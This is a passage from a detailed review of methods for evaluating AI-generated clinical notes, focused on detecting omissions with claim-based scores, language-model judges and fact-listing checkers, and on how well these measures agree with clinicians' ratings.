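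Stinard built a system that stores the status with each fact, and tested it on 400 questions about 43 hospital patients. Storing the status improved overall accuracy only when the system also chose facts to suit the question, for example by ignoring past conditions when asked about current ones. With both features, its accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary search, as measured by an automatic keyword score.

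Stinard designed the system, wrote the test and did the first round of checking, so an independent test would be more convincing. In that round, Stinard found faults in 56% of the automatically generated reference answers. For eight questions, the reference answer attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

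## Checking fact by fact with a language model

A negation detector works on one sentence at a time, whereas a language model can compare the whole consultation with the note. A model used this way is called a model judge. The simplest method is to give it the transcript and the draft note and ask, "Is anything missing?"

Alternatively, the model can first list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then answer a narrow question about each fact, such as "Does the note record a penicillin allergy?" For the invented consultation, that means eight questions instead of one broad one.

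The broad question is hard to answer because an omission leaves no words in the draft to check. The judge has to find the allergy in the transcript and then detect that it is missing from the draft.

### Comparing two notes claim by claim

The narrow questions can also come from a reference note. Hossain and colleagues describe two scores that work this way, DocLens and FactEHR. DocLens splits the reference note and the draft into single statements, called claims, such as "The patient stopped ramipril two weeks ago", and matches them. It counts unmatched reference claims as omissions and unmatched draft claims as inventions.

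FactEHR first drops any claim that the note it came from doesn't support, so that mistakes in splitting notes into claims don't affect the score. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the draft supports, and precision is the share of the draft's claims that the reference supports.

Unlike concept coverage, these scores fall when a draft reverses a symptom. The draft's "arm pain" contradicts the reference's "No arm pain", so neither claim has support in the other text. If the claims are the eight facts, the invented draft gets a recall of 50% and a precision of 67%, the same as in the hand count.

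Scoring by claims can also show a difference between two models that score similarly on concepts. On ACI-Bench, the concept recalls (MEDCON) of Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B were only about two points apart, but their claim recalls (FactEHR) were 76.8% and 82.9%.

Both scores still treat the clinician's note as the truth. In the rehabilitation sessions, the therapists' notes averaged 19.1 claims and the AI notes averaged 36.9, so even an AI note that included everything the therapist wrote would have had a precision of only about 50%. Taking the facts from the transcript avoids this problem, but a person or model then has to decide which facts matter.

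### How MED-OMIT weighs omissions

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, let a language model make that decision. Their method scores the subjective part of a note, which doctors use to work out what might be wrong with the patient. GPT-4 did each step in their tests:

1. It reads the conversation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses, from probable to unlikely.
2. It lists the facts in the conversation.
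3. It marks each fact that the note omits. The standard is strict, so if the patient reported "severe pain" and the note has only "pain", the fact counts as omitted.
4. It sorts the facts by how much they affect the list of diagnoses. Critical facts have a weight of 1, important ones 0.5 and all others 0.1.
5. For each diagnosis, it groups the facts that support it and the facts that count against it. It then divides each group into smaller sets of facts that point to the same process in the body. A fact in a set of $|S|$ facts gets a uniqueness score of $1/|S|$.
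6. Each omitted fact keeps the highest of its scores, and the total is the note's score.

$$\text{MED-OMIT} = \sum_{f \,\in\, \text{omissions}} \max\left(i_f,\, u_f^0, \ldots, u_f^k\right)$$

Here $i_f$ is the importance weight of fact $f$, and each $u_f$ is its uniqueness score in one of the sets it belongs to. A higher total means a worse note.

The uniqueness score is highest for facts that are the only evidence for or against a diagnosis. Pain and swelling in the same place are both evidence of inflammation, so each scores 0.5, and a note that leaves out one still contains the other. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a *Listeria* infection, that fact scores 1, even if the model rates the infection as unlikely.

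One of the paper's examples is a 49-year-old patient with heart failure who had become tired and dizzy. GPT-4's note left out five facts, with scores totalling 1.8. The patient's low haemoglobin, which could explain the tiredness, scored 1, and the slightly reduced heart function scored 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers, and the patient's denial of breathlessness or trouble lying flat scored 0.1 each.

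A holiday clearly matters less than an abnormal blood result. But many doctors would give the patient's denial of breathlessness when lying flat more weight than the cheeseburgers. Such breathlessness is a classic sign of worsening heart failure, and this patient also had some leg swelling.

Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 80.0% of the time on whether the note omitted the fact, and 89.3% of the time on the fact's importance. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance rating and changed it only if they disagreed, whereas they judged omissions without a suggested answer. On a separate set of 51 facts, all three doctors chose the same importance rating 78.4% of the time, although three-way agreement is harder to reach than agreement between one doctor and GPT-4.

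Many of the disagreements about omissions concerned facts that the summary partly included. For example, one patient reported dizziness and light-headedness, but the summary mentioned only light-headedness. In 35 cases, which appear to make up about half of the 66 disagreements, GPT-4 marked a fact as omitted and the doctor marked it as partly included.

The doctors rated only facts that GPT-4 had listed. If it had left an allergy off the list, the allergy couldn't have affected the note's score or the agreement figures.

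### Weighing the faults in the invented draft

The table applies the three importance weights to the invented draft and leaves out the uniqueness scores.

| Fact missing from the draft | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | 1 | A later prescriber may give penicillin |
| No arm pain | 1 | Counts against a heart problem |
| Stopped ramipril two weeks ago | 0.5 | Untreated high blood pressure may contribute to the symptoms |
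| Possible fever on Sunday | 0.5 | May point to an infection or inflammation |
| **Total** | **3.0** | |

The arm pain and the ramipril are commission errors, but they count here because the true statements are missing from the draft. Adding the allergy would lower the total to 2.0, while adding the fever would lower it only to 2.5, though either would raise recall by the same amount.

Giving the allergy a weight of 1 departs from MED-OMIT's instructions, which are to weight each fact only by how much it affects the diagnosis. A penicillin allergy doesn't help explain chest tightness, so GPT-4 would probably give it 0.1, for a total of 2.1. A hospital using this method would need to weight facts by their effect on treatment as well as diagnosis.

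The uniqueness scores could also change the result. If the possible fever were the only fact supporting an infection, its score would rise to 1 and the total to 3.5.

Invented facts add nothing to the total unless they replace a true fact. If the draft also contained a made-up aspirin allergy, it would still score 3.0. The total tends to be higher for long consultations, which contain more facts to omit, so it is best used to compare scribes on the same recordings.

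### Asking a judge whether anything is missing

If the simple question worked, it would save a lot of effort. To test it, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one fault. The sound notes are reference notes that they had corrected using their fact sheets. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and contains something added or altered in the other 202.

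Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other models. In the rest, the fact was usually still there in some form, or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers tested eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs, all with the same GPT model. The designs cover every combination of three choices:

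- The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note is complete.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The first test was whether the judge rated the faulty note below the same note without the fault. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

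A hospital checking a note has no error-free version to compare it with. The second test therefore measured how often each judge flagged a note shown on its own. The table shows results for three of the eight judge designs.

| Design | Pairs ranked correctly, added or altered content | Pairs ranked correctly, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
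| Support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, scored, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The second design's false-alarm rate limits its usefulness. It flags 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of the sound ones. The third design flags fewer notes, but it flags those with omissions hardly more often than sound ones.

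Changing the wording of the instructions helped only a little. The researchers also tested a judge that their company uses in its own evaluations. Its instructions included the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that line and a related phrase lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%. Each of the three versions flagged 12.1% of the sound notes.

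A likely explanation comes from Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*. They gave language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best average F1 was 71.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested three models on finding inserted lines, and the models found nearly all of them in the poems. On average, the three models' F1 was 56.9% lower for missing lines than for inserted ones.

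Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A deleted line leaves nothing for attention to pick out. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports the explanation, but markers can't help check a clinical note, because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omissions.

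The models tested in *AbsenceBench* date from early 2025, so their scores are only of historical interest. The task was also easier in one respect than checking a clinical note, because the lines that remained were identical in both texts, while a clinical note rewords nearly everything from the consultation.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues then built a checker that never asks the broad question:

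1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the others with the written severity rubric.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note, and a further check looks again at those it calls absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

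This checker flagged 72 of the 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 sound notes (2.7%). It flagged 39.7% of the notes that were missing a critical fact. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a doctor can look for a penicillin allergy, for example, without rereading the whole note.

The rule about critical facts detected more omissions than flagging notes with a low share of facts present. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On a smaller set of 151 pairs kept apart for testing, flagging by share detected 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule detected 20.6% using the same verdicts. Both methods had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

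The second successful method uses a single prompt, one of those the researchers produced with GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The prompt instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. With extended reasoning, which lets the judge work through the problem before answering, most sound notes scored exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

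The optimised prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the sound notes. It caught 58.9% of the critical omissions. One call cost about 5 cents, compared with 45 cents per note for the checker, but the prompt outputs only a number, so the doctor still has to find the omission.

Part of the improvement comes from the list alone. When the researchers put the checker's list in an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, the share of omission pairs ranked correctly rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786.

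A checker like this needs to be paired with another that catches invented content. Adding an invented symptom doesn't remove any true facts from a summary, so the coverage score correctly ranked only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, compared with 98% for the optimised prompt.

### Facts that appear somewhere else in the note

Both methods missed nearly all deletions when the note still stated the fact in full elsewhere. Suppose a note lists a penicillin allergy in the history and also says "Avoid amoxicillin, penicillin allergy" in the plan. Deleting the first mention removes the allergy from where most readers would look for it, but a search of the whole note still finds it. Of the 57 notes of this kind, the checker flagged none and the optimised prompt flagged four.

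A doctor who reads the whole note will still see the allergy, so these are arguably not omissions. But in 55 of the 61 such cases in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who checked only the allergy list would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section but haven't tested this. For allergies and current medication, the slot check described earlier could serve the same purpose if it looked only under the right heading.

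Excluding these 57 cases would raise the detection rate to 30.5% (72 of 236 omissions) for the checker and 44.1% (104 of 236) for the optimised prompt.

### How much depends on the model and its settings

The eight simple judges had no extended reasoning and could write only short answers. The researchers chose these settings to match companies' usual limits on cost and speed. They later gave several prompts a reasoning budget and tested them on the 151 pairs. The table shows the share of omission pairs ranked correctly.

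| Method | Without reasoning | With a high reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, one score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Ordinary judge with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt about omissions | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | Not tested |

Reasoning closed about half of the gap between the ordinary judge and the fact-by-fact check, which brought the ordinary judge level with the optimised prompt. The optimised wording may therefore matter less than the reasoning budget, but the researchers didn't test whether an ordinary judge with reasoning could also flag individual notes usefully.

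The results also depended on the model. With Google's Gemini model, the ordinary judge flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and only 2.1% of the sound ones. With the GPT model, the same prompt flagged 4.7% and 5.7% respectively. When the researchers flagged every note that Gemini scored below 10, detection rose to 44.9% and the false-alarm rate to 9.6%. This single simple question caught more omissions than the optimised prompt did with the GPT model, but with more false alarms.

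Gemini's reasoning couldn't be switched off completely, so the improvement may come from the model, the reasoning or both. Gemini still did worse on omissions, ranking 68% of those pairs correctly, compared with 96% of the pairs with added or altered content. Listing the facts first still helped, but less. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1% on the smaller set, the checker with Gemini as its judge detected 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for Gemini as an ordinary judge.

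Together, these results support the claim that model judges are worse at detecting omissions than false statements, and that a list of facts helps. They weaken the broader claim that judges can't detect omissions. A hospital with a newer model should test the simple question before paying for a more complicated system.

The checker may also have had an advantage because it starts by listing facts from the transcript, as the researchers did when they built their test. A cruder fact-listing method with different prompts ranked the omission pairs about equally well, so the result doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompts. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the checker and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which judgement came from which, and agreed with the checker every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, whose company sells evaluation tools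 and uses its own model judge. The researchers have published the pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can repeat the comparison.

### Results on notes from commercial scribes

Because planted omissions are more clear-cut than the ones scribes make, Fox and colleagues ran three of the methods on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The audit had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no error of any kind in the other 174.

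| Method | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact checker | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Optimised prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both fact-listing methods caught more omissions than in the earlier test, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- or eightfold. The checker examined about as many facts per note as before, but found an average of 2.0 missing, up from 1.1. Scribes' notes leave out more than a carefully repaired note with one fact removed.

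Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions. The strict panel in the audit rejected many suspected omissions, so a note with no verified error may still lack something. The checker flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them at least one fact it named matched that omission. The researchers matched facts to omissions by comparing words, so this is a rough check.

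The optimised prompt's rule failed because it relied on sound notes scoring exactly 10. More than 90% of them did in the first test, but only 55.8% of the scribes' notes with no verified error scored 10. When the researchers flagged only scores below 8, the prompt detected 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They chose this threshold using the same notes, so it may do worse on others. The original rule's false-alarm rate also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would have to set the threshold separately for each product.

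### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes, of which 150 have an omission, a rate close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found in their audit. At the rates measured on planted omissions, the checker would correctly flag 37 notes (24.6% of 150) and wrongly flag 23 (2.7% of 850). The optimised prompt would correctly flag 55 and wrongly flag 53.

The table adds the rates from the commercial scribes' notes. In it, every flag on a note with no verified error counts as a false alarm.

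| Method and source of the rates | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are correct | Unflagged notes that have an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, planted omissions | 37 | 23 | 62% | 113 of 940 (12%) |
| Optimised prompt, planted omissions | 55 | 53 | 51% | 95 of 892 (11%) |
| Checker, scribes' notes | 78 | 190 | 29% | 72 of 732 (10%) |
| Optimised prompt, scribes' notes, original rule | 128 | 376 | 25% | 22 of 496 (4%) |
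| Optimised prompt, scribes' notes, new threshold | 48 | 44 | 52% | 102 of 908 (11%) |

The flags are useful for deciding which notes to read first. About nine of 60 randomly chosen notes would have an omission, compared with 37 of the 60 that the checker flags in the first row.

However, a note without a flag is only slightly less likely than average to have an omission. Of all the notes, 15% have one, compared with 12% of the unflagged notes. Doctors who skipped their own review of unflagged notes would miss most of the omissions.

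The false-alarm counts are also uncertain, because the checker's 2.7% rate comes from three of 112 notes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, which would mean 8 to 65 false alarms.

### Similar and conflicting results

Model judges have also done poorly on a related task, recognising incomplete chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance, excluding one test in which the judges had an unfair advantage. Clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

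Even when a language model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often gave different reasons. In one case, the clinician faulted an answer for not warning a pregnant patient about weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge faulted it for not saying when to stop exercising. The main omissions they identified were the same in 24.6% of such cases, partly overlapped in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%. A hospital that counts only matching verdicts could therefore overestimate how well a judge works.

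Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly made the judges flag more answers. On one set of questions, GPT-5 Mini's recall rose from 68% to 84%, but its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Fox and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed their prompts.

The comparison is limited because a chatbot's answer has no transcript to check against, so judging it requires knowledge of what good advice would include. DeLucia and colleagues also tested only one recent model, GPT-5 Mini, alongside two older ones, and used GPT-5 Mini to decide whether the reasons matched.

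However, according to Fox and colleagues, Hussain and colleagues (2026) obtained higher F1 scores for omissions than for invented content in a study of mental health chatbots. This may be because F1 depends on how common an error is, as it does with negation detectors. Still, the study shows that the weakness on omissions doesn't appear in every task and on every measure.

### Showing the doctor which sentences to check

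A checker can also give the doctor a list of transcript sentences to review, without judging the whole note. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had GPT-5 Mini score each sentence of the source text for importance and for how likely the summary was to have left it out. The software shows the doctor a sentence if both scores are high enough. A separate check flags summary sentences that the source doesn't support.

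The main contribution is a way to choose the two thresholds. The researchers first decide what share of omissions they will accept missing, for example 15%. For each document, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\text{omitted sentences that the software doesn't show}}{\text{all omitted sentences}}$$

and a document with no omissions has a loss of 0. Using a set of labelled documents, the software tries pairs of thresholds, starting with those that show the most sentences. It keeps going as long as a statistical test gives 95% confidence that the average loss is at most 15%. From the pairs that pass, it chooses the one that gives doctors the fewest sentences to read.

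On ACI-Bench, this method showed the doctor 88.7% of the omitted sentences. To do so, it had to show 29.3% of the transcript, or about 15 sentences per consultation. Roughly 6 sentences per consultation were omissions, so about a third of those shown were worth adding. For long hospital records, doctors would have had to read more than 60% of the source text, which saves much less time.

This detection rate can't be compared directly with the 24.6% and 36.9% from Fox and colleagues, who wanted few false alarms per note. Bedi and colleagues accept many more because a doctor can dismiss an irrelevant sentence quickly. The 15% limit is an average, so the method can still hide every omission in a particular patient's note. The limit also holds only for documents like those used to set the thresholds, so a hospital would have to set them again with its own notes.

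GPT-5 labeled which sentences were important and which ones the summary had left out. On ACI-Bench, its omission labels matched those of clinicians with an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.72 between two clinicians. The guarantee therefore covers omissions as labeled by GPT-5, unless a hospital pays clinicians to label the documents.

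## Testing the measures against doctors' judgement

The invented draft scores 57% when a person counts its facts, 67% on negation F1 and 86% on concept F1. To find out which of these figures deserves trust, researchers compare automatic scores with clinicians' opinions of the same notes:

1. Several clinicians rate the notes independently, without seeing the automatic score or knowing who or what wrote each note.
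2. The researchers measure how well the clinicians agree with one another. If they disagree widely, their ratings can't show whether the score is any good.
3. The researchers compare the score with the clinicians' ratings, using notes that played no part in designing the score.

The notes used for testing should also resemble the ones the score will be used on. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that a model judge's agreement with experts may change with the task, model, prompt or criteria.

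### What a correlation can hide

Researchers usually report the third step as a correlation, which is 1 if the score and the doctors order the notes identically, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if the orders are opposite. Pearson's correlation uses the marks themselves, while Spearman's uses only each note's rank:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of notes and $d$ is the difference between a note's two ranks.

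Suppose doctors rank 100 notes and put two that omit allergies at the bottom. An automatic score puts those two at the top and keeps the other 98 in the doctors' order. Each of the 98 moves down two places and each of the two moves up 98, so the squared differences in rank add up to 19,600 and the rank correlation is 0.88. Most researchers would call that excellent, although the score rates the two most dangerous notes as the best.

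Serious errors are rare. In Taylor's pilot, physicians judged that an omission posed a serious risk in 2% of drafts, so a random sample of 100 notes would contain about two such cases. A useful test therefore needs extra notes with known serious errors. Its results should include how many of those notes the score flags and how many sound notes it flags by mistake.

Reporting only the share of faulty texts that a judge flags can be misleading. Fox and colleagues gave a model judge 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection in which physicians had labelled the errors. None of the errors was an omission. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well raised the share of faulty texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of sound texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. With the false-alarm rate held at 10%, the judge caught the same share of errors with either prompt.

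### The copying network and the "no" marker

Joshi and colleagues, who proposed concept F1 and negation F1 in 2020, also asked doctors to judge the summaries they had scored. They split 25,000 typed telemedicine conversations into snippets, each running from one question by the doctor to the next. Doctors from the service read 3,000 snippets and summarised the 1,690 that contained relevant history. If a sentence was a denial, they put a marker for "no" in front of it. The researchers used 1,365 of these snippets for training, 158 for tuning and 167 for the final test.

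Their baseline was a pointer-generator network, which builds a summary one word at a time. For each word, it can copy from the dialogue or generate from a fixed vocabulary. A later version could also produce the "no" marker. The probability that the next word is $w$ is then

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + c\,A(w) + m\,N(w)$$

The weights $g$ (generate), $c$ (copy) and $m$ (marker) add up to 1. $V(w)$ is the network's probability for $w$ within the fixed vocabulary, $A(w)$ is its total attention to the places where $w$ occurs in the dialogue, and $N(w)$ is 1 for the marker and 0 for everything else. The baseline has only the first two terms.

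Training on the medical snippets raised the average $g$ from 0.2 to 0.4. A network that generates more can also invent more, so the researchers added a penalty proportional to $g$, which pushed the network back towards copying. Another version also had extra attention on words such as "no" and "nope". The full version combined the penalty on $g$, the marker, and extra attention on negation words and medical concepts.

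Two doctors compared each version's summaries with the baseline's. They saw each snippet with its two summaries in random order, without knowing which model had written which. They could choose either summary, "both" or "none".

| Version | Negation F1 | Concept F1 | ROUGE-L | Doctors preferred it | Doctors preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.1 | 69.1 | 52.6 | – | – |
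| Copying penalty | 67.3 | 72.8 | 55.4 | 37.1% | 18.5% |
| Copying penalty and attention to negation | 72.2 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 37.7% | 22.7% |
| Full version | 78.0 | 70.6 | 55.2 | 26.9% | 25.7% |

The doctors preferred the copying version twice as often as the baseline, although it had the lowest negation F1. They showed almost no preference between the baseline and the full version, which had the highest negation F1. Of 167 snippets, they preferred the full version on about 45 and the baseline on about 43.

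Joshi and colleagues attribute the copying version's success to readability, which negation F1 doesn't measure. For example, one patient, asked about the colour of the phlegm, typed "dark green" twice. The copying version wrote "the phlegm is dark green dark green", while the full version wrote "has dark green dark green color", which omits the phlegm. Readability isn't the whole explanation, though. When the doctors graded summaries separately, they found all or most of the relevant facts in 80% of the copying version's summaries, compared with 60% of the baseline's.

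The doctors may also have given too little weight to negation. For the patient who typed "nope my back feels fine", the copying version produced "back is back. thanks for letting me." Both versions with attention to negation wrote "no back hurt". This kind of advantage can appear only in snippets that contain a denial, so averaging the doctors' preferences over all snippets could hide it. To separate the two explanations, doctors would have to judge the snippets with denials separately and mark each reversal.

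The conflict between the score and the doctors' judgement may also be smaller than it looks. On the 158 tuning snippets, the copying version's negation F1 was 76.9, almost level with the full version's 77.3 and well above the baseline's 71.2. Its poor result on the test set could be partly due to chance. The doctors never saw the version with the highest negation F1, 81.5, so it is unknown whether they would have liked it.

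### Which scores track omissions and which track inventions

Moramarco and colleagues also compared 18 types of automatic score with the errors that their five GPs had listed in the PriMock57 notes. For each consultation, the GPs had corrected the clinician's note and four AI notes. The AI notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. These notes came from 2022 models, so the error rates are only of historical interest, but the notes contained plenty of errors for testing the scores.

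The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the number of errors, with signs set so that a higher figure means a better predictor. BLEU is a word-overlap score from machine translation. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

| Measure | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.607 | 0.306 |
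| ROUGE-L recall | 0.374 | 0.660 |
| BLEU | 0.447 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore | 0.530 | 0.645 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.566 | 0.531 |
| Concept F1, using SNOMED CT | 0.447 | 0.449 |
| Number of sentences in the note | 0.520 | 0.183 |

Recall tracks omissions and precision tracks false statements, so a buyer who sees only an F1 score, which combines the two, can't tell which problem a scribe has. The concept score did no better than simpler measures. It predicted incorrect statements less well than the number of sentences in the note did, because longer notes tended to contain more mistakes.

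These correlations also overstate how well the measures match doctors' judgement. They average over three reference texts, one of which is the AI note after a GP had corrected it. Anything the GP left unchanged matches automatically, and this reference doesn't exist until a GP has corrected the note. The concept score's correlation with the time GPs spent editing was 0.508 with the corrected note as the reference, 0.334 with the consulting clinician's note and 0.118 with the GPs' own notes from the recording. For BERTScore, the correlations were 0.688, 0.497 and 0.340.

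In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested 21 scores on seven collections. For three of the collections, annotators with medical backgrounds listed the facts in each text and counted the critical ones that were missing or invented. For the other four, which contain sections of clinical notes, annotators highlighted wrong phrases and marked where something was missing.

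The table shows three of the scores. BERTScore recall measures how well the draft covers the reference's meaning. MedBARTScore uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given the other, and counts medical words double. MIST compares UMLS concepts and gives partial credit for related ones. A good score falls as errors rise, so correlations near −1 are best.

| Texts | BERTScore recall and omissions | MIST and omissions | MedBARTScore and inventions |
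|---|---|---|---|
| 400 short summaries of dialogues | −0.71 | −0.51 | −0.46 |
| 182 radiology summaries | −0.73 | −0.52 | −0.28 |
| 54 longer clinical notes | −0.85 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| 9,222 note sections, in four collections | −0.16 to −0.19 | −0.02 to −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.46 |

BERTScore recall accounts for about 72% of the variation in omissions on the 54 longer notes (0.85 squared), but less than 4% on the note sections. The cause of the difference is unclear because both the texts and the method of counting changed. In the note sections, for instance, an error was counted again each time it was repeated. But the highlighting method is close to how companies review notes in practice, so the weak correlations may be more realistic.

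MedBARTScore tracked invented content best overall, with an average correlation of −0.38. MIST hardly tracked it (−0.02), because it measures how much of the reference a note covers, and adding something false does little to reduce that coverage.

Neither team reported separate correlations for reversed denials. A reversal counted as one incorrect statement among many, so a high correlation with incorrect statements doesn't show that a score would change when a summary lists arm pain that the patient denied.

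### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A score that works for one kind of text may fail on another. METEOR, which matches words and their synonyms, was among the three scores that Moramarco and colleagues recommended. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* tested four text-similarity scores, and METEOR had the lowest correlation with physicians' marks (0.240). BERTScore reached 0.406, and GPT-4, given a reference answer, reached 0.758. Those texts were answers to patients, so even GPT-4's result doesn't establish how well it would judge a clinical note.

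Checks on individual claims that appear in a summary can closely match clinicians' judgement. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. The test did not cover information the summaries left out.

*OmitEHR* (2026) tested the detection of omissions, the harder part of the problem, also on summaries of hospital stays. For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions found by each of two systems, without knowing which system had found which.

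| Suspected omissions confirmed | OmitEHR | Language-model judge (GPT-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 83 of 250 (33.2%) |
| By both clinicians | 71 of 250 (28.4%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |

OmitEHR clearly did better overall, although the two systems were about equal when the clinicians judged only each system's top suggestion. The clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that at least one of them had confirmed, so OmitEHR's precision could be 28% if they must agree or 56% if one clinician's confirmation is enough. The review also can't show how many omissions both systems missed.

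Complaints from clinicians who use a scribe offer another test. A working omission check should find more missing facts in notes whose clinicians complained of missing content. Gupta and colleagues decided in advance which automatic check should match each type of complaint, then compared the rates. Only the check for separate diagnoses lumped under one heading found more faults in the notes with the matching complaint; the omission check did not. This is a warning sign but not proof of failure, because a clinician may complain about one important fact while the check counts every missing fact, and many clinicians never comment.

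In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) turned user feedback into a list of questions to ask about every note. Using data from more than 21,000 consultations, they found that the checklist predicted human ratings better than the other methods they tried. Most of the researchers work for Abridge, which sells an AI scribe. A checklist built from complaints is also likely to be weakest on faults that users easily overlook, such as a missing allergy.

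### The doctors' ratings are unreliable too

Many researchers rate notes with the PDQI-9, a questionnaire with nine items: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. Each item gets 1 to 5 points, so totals run from 9 to 45.

If a rater gives the invented draft 2 for accuracy, 2 for thoroughness and 5 for everything else, it scores 39 out of 45 despite three faults graded critical. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, which used a version of the scale, notes that it was "not designed to assess the presence or absence of specific note components".

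Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, tested the scale on 220 notes from an Australian emergency department, half of them typed by human scribes. Two people rated all but three of the notes, and their total scores had a correlation of only 0.07. One note received 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. The average score was 37.8, slightly below the invented draft's score of 39.

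Correlations can be low when all the notes are about equally good, because there is little difference to detect. But Walker and colleagues also had nine raters score the same four notes, chosen as examples of good and poor quality, and the scores didn't distinguish the good notes from the poor ones. Some raters were stricter than others. One gave every note 4 for accuracy, reasoning that a person who wasn't at the visit couldn't judge it.

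Even on simpler questions, the two raters agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. They agreed 88% of the time on whether they could manage the patient using only the note, but about 92% of the answers were "yes", so chance alone would produce roughly 86% agreement. On whether the note left anything out, they agreed 55% of the time, compared with about 51% by chance.

Weiner and colleagues cite earlier work to describe the PDQI-9 as valid and highly reliable. Differences in rating conditions may explain why this conflicts with the emergency raters' results. The scale's developers gave raters the whole patient record and found that a rating took 7 to 10 minutes, whereas the emergency raters had no training, saw one note and spent about three minutes rating it. But *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* reports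 that pairs of residents rating AI summaries on eight of the items gave the same mark 62% of the time, and that their average weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) was only 0.19.

A related scale for AI summaries of patient records, the PDSQI-9, has had better results. According to *Artificial Authority*, Croxford and colleagues found agreement of 0.818 between a model judge's scores and clinicians' scores, where 1 is perfect. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, and the physicians took about 10 minutes. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce an overall quality rating, but that rating can stay high even if the summary omits an allergy.

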